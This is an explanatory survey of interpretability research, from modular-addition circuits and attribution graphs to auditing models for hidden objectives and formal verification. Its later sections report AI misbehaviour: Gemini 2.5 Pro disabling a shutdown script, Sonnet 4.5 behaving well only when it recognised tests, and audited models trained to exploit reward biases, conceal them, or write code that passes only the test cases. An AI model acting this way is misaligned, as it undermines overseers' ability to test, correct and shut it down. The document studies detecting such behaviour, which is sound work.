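Researchers have set a network's weights by hand to do modular addition and have also reverse engineered networks that learned it, so we can compare the two approaches directly on this task. Adding a and b modulo p means adding them and taking the remainder after division by p. For example, a clock counts hours modulo 12, so four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

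### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights to add modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Beckmann and Queloz recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

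Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats each number as a point on a circle. It places a at the angle 2πka/p and represents the point by its coordinates, the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the points wind round the circle. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates for a + b:

- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
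- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

A full turn leads back to the starting point, so sums with the same remainder after division by p land on the same point of the circle. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest for the correct answer.

With p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and k = 1, each step round the circle is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59. These are the coordinates of the point at 144 degrees, where 2 is, so 2 gets the highest score.

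| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answers 0.998, which barely separates them. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high at some frequencies scores low at others.

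A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output badly hurt the network's performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each based on a single frequency, and accuracy did not change.

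They then used the explanation to study training. The circular mechanism began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came as the network lost its memorised answers. Memorisation and rotation both got the training pairs right, but weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights, favoured rotation. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never generalised.

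### The same function by hand

A programmer can get the same answers from one line of Python:

```python
c = (a + b) % 113
```

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed how to write down a network's weights for the task. Each hidden neuron adds up its inputs and squares the total. It has a frequency k and three shifts, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, which move its waves along. Its weights are:

- from the first number, cos(2πka/p + φ₁)
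- from the second number, cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)
- to each possible answer, cos(2πkc/p + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

Squaring the sum of the first two produces, among other terms, a wave that depends on a + b. When the output weight multiplies this wave, the shifts cancel and leave cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the same score that Nanda and colleagues found. The other terms keep a shift. Because Gromov chose φ₁ and φ₂ at random, these terms largely cancel across many neurons, while the useful ones add up.

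This makes the hand-set network approximate, and it needs many neurons to be accurate. Trained networks of the same design reached perfect accuracy with fewer, because gradient descent adjusted the shifts instead of leaving them random. Their shifts also roughly followed Gromov's rule. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the recipe to sums of many terms and again finds similar weights in trained networks. Gromov's networks generalised without weight decay, unlike those of Nanda and colleagues.

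Gromov's networks could also learn to multiply modulo p, for which he had no formula. Training had gone further than hand design, though perhaps not much further. If p is prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single base, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵, which is 2. A designer could relabel the numbers by their exponents, reuse the weights for addition modulo p − 1, and handle 0 separately.

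The line of code is enough for anyone who only wants the answers. Its author has to know what a remainder is. Gromov needed trigonometry and the idea of making waves cancel to build a network by hand, but training one requires neither. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports training 151 similar networks in 11 to 12 minutes each on a single graphics card. Explaining one network took Nanda and colleagues "significant amounts of manual effort", even though they knew the answer to every sum and enough mathematics to recognise the waves. They learned how a trained network does addition and how the mechanism forms, which nobody could have learned from the line of code.

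This supports Krueger's view that building is easier than extracting, but modular addition is a very favourable case because people already knew the principle. The hand-set weights are weaker support than the code. Gromov's paper cites an earlier online version of Nanda's analysis, so it is unclear how easily someone could have found those weights without reverse engineering.

### An explanation that kept changing

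Zhong, Liu and colleagues soon showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that rotation was not the only method. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and called the rotation method the clock. In a variant whose attention always weighted both numbers equally, they found a method nobody had described before, which they called the pizza.

The pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the example modulo 5, the midpoint between 3 and 4 is at 252 degrees. Doubling this gives 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. The midpoint between 0 and 2 also leads to the right answer, but it is only 0.31 from the centre of the circle, compared with 0.81 for the first midpoint, so the correct answer gets a lower score. The clock would score both pairs equally.

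For each of three circles in one such network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for 75%. Many other networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their standard for a circle was strict, which may be why *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of the task.

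Neither account explained how the main layer of neurons turned its inputs into its outputs. Yip and colleagues found that in pizza networks, each neuron in effect contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, and the total area gives the score. They also found that the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in a supposed pizza network's final scores, while the pizza formula accounted for 86%. Weaker waves at twice the main frequencies made up for the pizza method's low scores on pairs at opposite sides of the circle.

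McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to unify these methods in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They compare the methods to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by 7 and 13 identify it modulo 91. Each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the groups overlap at the correct one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. This description fits many more networks than the clock does, partly because it leaves out how each network carries out the steps.

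Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and disputed the distinction between clocks and pizzas. They examined hundreds of trained networks, and also a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published. In those two, the signals reaching the neurons formed nearly the same disc. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the attention heads mostly add the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates as the clock requires.

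Work in 2026 has concentrated on why training finds these mechanisms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account, which covers two-layer networks without attention. Each of the 512 neurons in the main example settled on one frequency, and its output shift was twice its input shift. The doubling is Gromov's rule for a network that treats both numbers alike. For a simplified version, He, Wang and colleagues proved that frequencies compete within each neuron during training and that the random starting weights determine which one dominates.

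*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier work on the mechanism has not fully explained why training should produce waves. The waves and the cosine scores have held up well since 2023, but researchers have revised their account of the steps in between several times, even though modular addition is one of the most closely studied tasks in the field.

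### From an explanation to a guarantee

An explanation would be more useful for safety if people could use it to prove something about the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method called compact proofs, in which researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. A good explanation should give a high minimum without much computation.

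In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a different task, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small transformers and found that these give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whichever number gets the most. The table shows average results for three of their proofs.

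| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trying all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Treating the network's three internal paths separately | 95.31% | About 34 million |
| Also using the explanation of what the paths do | 70.2% | About 2 million |

Using the explanation saves an enormous amount of computation but weakens the guarantee, because the networks contain small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. These do little harm in practice, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way.

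Yip and colleagues met the same problem when they applied the method to the neurons in a modular addition network. Their proofs put an upper limit of 48% to 70% on the error of the rectangle account, depending on the frequency. The actual errors, found by trying every input, were between 3% and 5%. Such proofs would be needed for networks with too many inputs to try, unlike modular addition, where a computer can quickly check every sum. But the worst-case assumptions tend to overstate the error more as a network gets more parts.

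### Whether anyone has extracted something new

LawrenceC conceded to Krueger that no algorithm extracted from a large network would have been harder to write by hand than to extract. Modular addition isn't a counterexample, because the networks studied are small and the operation takes one line of code. The sorting and counting programs that Huang and colleagues recovered from small transformers are also easy to write by hand.

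The pizza method is a better candidate because people learned of it from a network. But they could already do the same task more simply, so they gained a new method but not a better program.

AI systems have also discovered useful algorithms, including faster ways to multiply matrices and sort short lists. These don't meet the challenge either, because the systems output the algorithms directly, so nobody had to extract them from the weights.

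The strongest counterexample comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In 2023 Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its internal activations for concepts missing from human games. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. Four players are too few to rule out an effect of practice. Nobody had written the concepts down as rules, so the grandmasters had only examples to learn from.

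LawrenceC's claim still appears to hold, because it was about algorithms. But the chess study suggests that people can learn new things from the inside of a network, which was Wentworth's main reason for studying the elephant.

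## How much of large language models has been reverse engineered

Nobody has come close to reverse engineering a whole large language model. The most detailed accounts explain how a model chose one word in response to one prompt. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a set of these accounts for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings.

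### Splitting activity into features

Because of superposition, one neuron helps represent several features, so researchers need a way to separate them. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained on a model's activations. It converts the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Each entry in the list stands for a candidate feature with its own direction, and the directions together make up a dictionary. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once.

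In the earlier example, where two neurons represent three features, an autoencoder that has learned the three directions can rebuild the activations exactly when only the first feature is present. When the first two are present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, but a simple autoencoder measures each feature at half its true strength. It therefore identifies the right features but rebuilds the activations as 0.25 and 0.43, half their actual values. Autoencoders for real models can use better methods to measure features, but they also leave part of the activity unexplained.

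A dictionary shows which features are active but not how the model computes one from another. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input. The transcoder imitates only a model's layers of neurons, not its attention heads. Its features at layer m read that layer's input and can contribute to the output of layer m and every later layer:

- aₘ = f(Eₘxₘ)
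- ŷₘ = D₁ₘa₁ + D₂ₘa₂ + … + Dₘₘaₘ

Here xₘ is the input to layer m, aₘ lists the activations of the features computed from it, and ŷₘ is the predicted output. Training sets the matrices E and D, and f sets any value below a threshold to zero. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and real outputs, plus a penalty for active features.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active for each word or piece of a word. Its normalised error was about 22%, where zero would mean perfect prediction.

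### Tracing one answer

Researchers can swap a model's neurons for the transcoder's features to get a replacement model with more readable parts, but it only roughly copies the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer research model on words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's in 50% of cases.

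To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the copy at every layer by adding back whatever the features failed to predict. They also reuse the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

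With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation multiplied by a constant, and the later feature's total input is the sum of these effects. An attribution graph shows the words, features, errors and outputs as points, and the effects as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. It typically removes about nine tenths of the points, and the smaller graph still explains about four fifths of the behaviour that the full graph explained. People then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

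For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows both a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the chain in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which it shouldn't have done if it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

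The method can also reveal mechanisms that researchers didn't expect. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. They had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of that line. Suppressing "rabbit" made Haiku write a different line that ended in "habit". They found signs of such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

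Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, reports that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since worked together to replicate and extend these graphs.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

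Part of what the graphs leave out is how attention works. Given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that responds to text following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

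The errors that researchers add back can also hide the part of the computation they want to see. Haiku refused a request for malware that Ameisen and colleagues had written in scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the points in the graph for the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace what led to the refusal. The prompt was very unlike the transcoder's training text. This is a serious weakness for safety work, which often deals with unusual inputs.

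People also make mistakes when they label features. For addition, the researchers could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled many features by relying on sample texts. For example, they had labelled one feature as being for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A feature for refusing harmful requests can't be checked this thoroughly, because nobody can make a complete list of inputs to test it on.

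Finally, a transcoder may predict the right activations through steps the model doesn't use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from 2026, tested transcoders on a toy network whose circuits were already known. It found that they could represent a calculation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts, and that the usual penalties on active features could encourage this. This error removes intermediate steps rather than inventing them, so it probably doesn't undermine the Dallas result. But a graph that shows only shortcuts is weak evidence that a model isn't reasoning in steps.

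Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict how suppressing one feature affects another in the original model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the intervention and much worse many layers later.

### The dispute over ambition

Shortly after Anthropic published these papers, Amodei bet that reliable diagnosis would be possible within five to ten years. Other researchers concluded from much the same evidence that the field should adopt more modest goals, or should have had them from the start.

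In their AI Frontiers essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to other complex systems, which they argue people understand through large-scale patterns rather than by following every part. They also argue that a model with a terabyte of weights probably has no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Like Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression, this leaves open whether some parts of a model have short explanations. Their stronger evidence is a Google DeepMind project in which researchers spent months studying how a model with 70 billion weights picks the letter in multiple-choice questions. The researchers' explanation worked only partially when they changed the format of the questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns across the whole network that correspond to high-level concepts.

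In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, partly because its members were disappointed by their own and others' progress. According to a summary by the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The team now starts from a safety problem, picks a measurable proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve the model's internals.

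*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that a research team that had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders cut back this work because they didn't seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. The team had judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features, but improvement on this measure didn't show what they could be used for. In practical tests, the researchers expected a classifier based on a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were still good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features for whether a model has learned facts about a person.

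The team's best evidence for its new approach comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When interpretability researchers found a direction in the activations connected with recognising tests and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to understand the rest of the model, and sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simpler method.

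In another case, the team explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

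Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares simple methods to looking for a bug by printing a few values as a program runs. A programmer who uses a debugger, which shows everything the program is doing, often finds that several of their assumptions were wrong. He also thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working on future AI systems, or to give some warning before it fails, if developers know why it works.

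Gao's main evidence is that circuits have become simpler. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model completes a sentence with the right name. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues have explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They did this in networks they trained from scratch to be easier to read, so the comparison doesn't show the same progress on ordinary models. Gao acknowledges this but expects the methods can be extended to ordinary models.

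He also points out that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure its progress.

One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Having plenty of time for each question doesn't solve the problem, because a complete answer must also rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change that answer. Even approximate answers are difficult, because when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate. The commenter still wanted some people to pursue Gao's research because it might produce new tools.

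Another commenter thought that simpler methods would ultimately achieve less. If developers train a model until a detector for bad behaviour stops reacting, they may end up with a model that hides the behaviour better. Someone who understood the cause could correct it directly. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* instead objects that the method selects for work that beats simple baselines on some measure rather than work that produces understanding.

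Neither side has shown that a large model can be understood completely, and they mostly disagree about whether to spend years trying. For someone deciding whether to release a model now, the Sonnet 4.5 result is more useful than any complete circuit so far, but it doesn't show which approach will work on more capable models.

### Searching for one hidden objective

In 2025 a group at Anthropic tested whether people could find a single undesired property in a model without understanding the whole model. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. One such bias was higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also began to exploit others that only the documents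 had described, and the researchers trained it not to reveal this when asked.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. In his essay, Amodei cites the exercise as a reason for optimism because some of the successful teams used interpretability tools.

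However, this result doesn't show how much the internal methods contributed, because all three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. They used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the data. The data also included documents that described the biases outright, and a developer can't count on finding anything so explicit if a model becomes misaligned by accident.

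Lindsey and colleagues later applied their graphs to the same model, this time knowing the answer. They found a feature for the reward-model biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. It was active in only one when they kept the same text but removed the conversation format. The model tended to follow a requested poem with a second poem about having written the first. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.

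The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The bias features contributed to this answer, but several other pathways contributed more. Lindsey and colleagues think that training had also taught the model to associate recipes directly with chocolate. An auditor could therefore find the hidden objective and still miss most of what produces one of its effects.

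### AI agents as auditors

Researchers can't easily repeat an auditing exercise with people who already know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit 56 models. Each was a version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else.

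The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. They also used a weaker and a stronger method to train the models not to confess. In every audit the agent could talk to the model, and in most it had one extra tool. The agent then made ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any was right. The table shows some of the results.

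| Extra tool | Audits with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes many pieces of text for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI model gets the audited model to write what a user might say | 53.2% |
| A second AI model supplies many openings that the audited model's replies must start with | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
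| Replies from the audited model after steering its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Of the tools in the table, only honesty steering uses the model's internals, and it made the agent worse. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. This is also a reason for some caution about the 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5, since steering can change more about a model than researchers intend.

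The agent also tried sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are AI models that describe activations in words. The five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

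Autoencoders helped most clearly when the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles raised the count to 14, but two of the prompting tools reached 15 without access to the model's internals.

None of the internal tools helped the agent discover the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. One likely reason is that the autoencoders and oracles examined the model's activity on 50 general prompts, and a feature that depends on who the user is might not have been active on any of them. When the agent had the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of models with the weaker training.

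The agent caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use the tools better. The models they audited may be easier to audit than a naturally misaligned one, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave readable traces.

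Developers who have a copy of the model from before this training can look for the traces directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model's weights before and after the training, and reports that the changes in behaviour are concentrated in the strongest direction of the difference. It also describes a method that compares only the two models' outputs.

The human teams had been able to search the training data, but none of the tools in AuditBench did this. Having the model continue a text may partly substitute for such a search, because a model trained on documents tends to write similar ones. This tool worked best on models trained on documents, with a success rate of up to 86.6%.

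### Why finding nothing proves little

Nanda used to think interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but can't so easily fake its internal processes. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he rejects this argument because it treats the flaws of behavioural tests as fatal and overlooks equally serious flaws in interpretability. Researchers' tools miss features, and there are no known correct answers to check the results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules of thumb alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception is among the cleaner ones, but isn't sure. Even if it is, researchers who found no deception would still need to know that they hadn't missed it.

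He doesn't expect interpretability or behavioural tests to make superintelligent AI highly reliable without a breakthrough, but he still recommends combining imperfect methods that fail in different ways.

One commenter replied that people might not need to explain everything. If they understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where deception might be hiding. Another commenter agreed in principle but said that existing explanations address tiny parts of a model and cover perhaps 20% to 50% of those parts. Nanda worried that the part people thought they understood might still contain something harmful, for instance in the exact values of the activations. The replacement models show that this proposal is far from practical. Running one without its corrections amounts to running only the explained part, at least for the layers of neurons, and the best replacement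 for the 18-layer model chose the same word as the original in half of the test cases.

Other commenters thought the post underrated the distinct value of examining a model's internals. Companies work hard to make a model's answers sound friendly, so in commercial models the internals may be less misleading than the answers. Another commenter argued that auditors only need to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling as developers train each new model. That would take much less than a complete account of the model, but it would still require a working measure of deception.

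A commenter familiar with neuroscience supported Nanda, and thought the problems that hold neuroscience back would remain even if experiments were as easy as they are on artificial networks. Many interpretability researchers seem to assume that neuroscience would succeed under those conditions. The fly nerve-cord simulation and the microprocessor study both support the commenter's view, although engineers did eventually explain the microprocessor.

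Partial explanations are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit would find it 22% of the time, the average success rate for the hardest models in AuditBench. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. With the 86.6% success rate of the best tool on the easiest models, it would fall to 12%. Both calculations assume that the audit never raises a false alarm. Lindsey and colleagues think their own method would probably miss important problems, so they would count its finding nothing wrong with a model as very modest evidence of safety.

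Repeating an audit doesn't help much if it misses the same things every time, which is why Nanda wants methods that fail in different ways. Giving the agent Petri's reports made it slightly worse overall, but it detected one model family's habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits with the reports, compared with 17 by conversation alone. An internal method could likewise be worth using if it catches problems that questioning misses, even if it usually does worse. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is the best example so far, because the behavioural tests had found nothing until researchers changed the model's activations.

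## Systems built so that their makers can understand them

Auditors of language models work with systems that nobody designed to be easy to audit. Some software engineers instead decide in advance what they want to prove about a system and leave out whatever would make the proof too hard. Their most impressive result is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel that a team in Australia finished verifying in 2009. Several research groups now hope to do something similar for AI.

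### A kernel with a proof

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel whose designers moved as much as they could into ordinary programs outside it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that this left 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

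The team described the kernel three times, in increasing detail. The table shows how each description handles the choice of which thread (a running task) gets the processor next.

| Description | What it requires | Lines in the proof software |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Run any thread that is ready, or none | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | Run the ready thread with the highest priority, and let equals take turns | 13,000 |
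| C program | Do this with particular lists and memory addresses | 15,000 |

They then proved that each description does only what the one above it allows. Suppose the C program is in state s, which matches state σ of the specification. If the program can move from s to s′, the specification must allow a move from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. If this holds for every possible move, the program can never do anything the specification forbids. The proof places no limits on how other programs behave, so it also covers malicious ones. It implies that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop.

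Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Eleven of those 20 went into seL4 itself, and the rest went into reusable tools and libraries. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of C. People wrote it by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked every step.

The proof also found mistakes that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification found 144 more. Many were simple slips. For example, the hardware reports 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of the code checked for 0.

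Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the assembly code were correct, and their proof left out about 1,200 lines of code that run only when the machine starts. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the compiled program in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, so they no longer had to trust the compiler. The seL4 project still runs tests, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

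A proof of this kind cannot show that the specification describes what people want. Klein and colleagues accept the objection that the kernel might have the same bugs as its specification, but answer that the specification is easier to check because it is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts.

### Designing for the proof

The seL4 team could not have carried out their proof on an ordinary kernel, at least not with a manageable amount of work. Most of the work went into invariants, statements that must always be true, such as that every item in a list points back to the item before it. Any operation in the kernel could break an invariant, so the team had to show that none did. They proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first stage of the proof.

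The designers therefore tried to limit how much any piece of code could affect. For example, in many systems an interrupt, which is a signal from a device, can make the processor switch to other code at almost any moment, even when a list is only half updated. seL4 checks for interrupts only at a few points where the team could prove that switching was safe. The programmers also gave up several common features of C, such as jumping to an arbitrary line.

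Changes that affected many parts of the design still took a lot of work to verify. After finishing the first stage, the team added a faster way for programs to reply to messages. This changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. Verifying a new feature that didn't affect the existing ones took less than a week.

These restrictions slowed seL4 surprisingly little. In the 1970s a group at UCLA tried to verify a kernel, and the simplifications they needed made it about ten times slower. seL4 could send a message between programs in 224 processor cycles, while a comparable kernel that used hand-tuned assembly code took 206 on the same hardware. The proof did not yet cover the fast version of seL4 in 2009, but the team verified it later.

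Holtman had this practice in mind when he compared deep networks to tangled code. The practice also shows that a system can be much easier to understand than its rivals and still compete with them, which Krueger's argument depends on. But a kernel has a fairly narrow job, and its designers knew how to do it before they started.

### Guarantees around an opaque AI

Seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a way to get comparable guarantees for AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components:

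- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of driving rules ranked by priority. The world model would describe the car's other parts, the road, the weather and how other drivers behave. Monitors would check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still held. If they did not, a backup system would take over with a smaller set of rules.

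The world model is necessary because harm happens outside the computer. Without one, a verifier can establish which outputs follow from which inputs, but not what those outputs will cause. Verifying seL4 didn't require a world model because its specification describes the computer's own memory and the requests that programs make.

The AI itself can remain opaque, because nobody needs to know how it came up with an action if the verifier can show that the action is safe. The proposal requires people to understand the world model and the specification instead of the network, which is different from building a network out of understood parts. In principle, it offers assurance without mechanistic interpretability, but the verifier must still do the hard computations involved in checking large networks if it has to cover everything they might output.

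The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this minimum is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

### Harm in the open world

The main objection is that people can't write down what harm is, or model the world well enough to predict it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss both problems at length, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who receives it, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. But then they would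 need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes, and finding one is one of the main goals of interpretability research.

Developers can also choose something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. This may work until an AI starts optimising for it. An AI that plans well may find actions that score as safe but still hurt people, so a more capable AI needs a more accurate specification.

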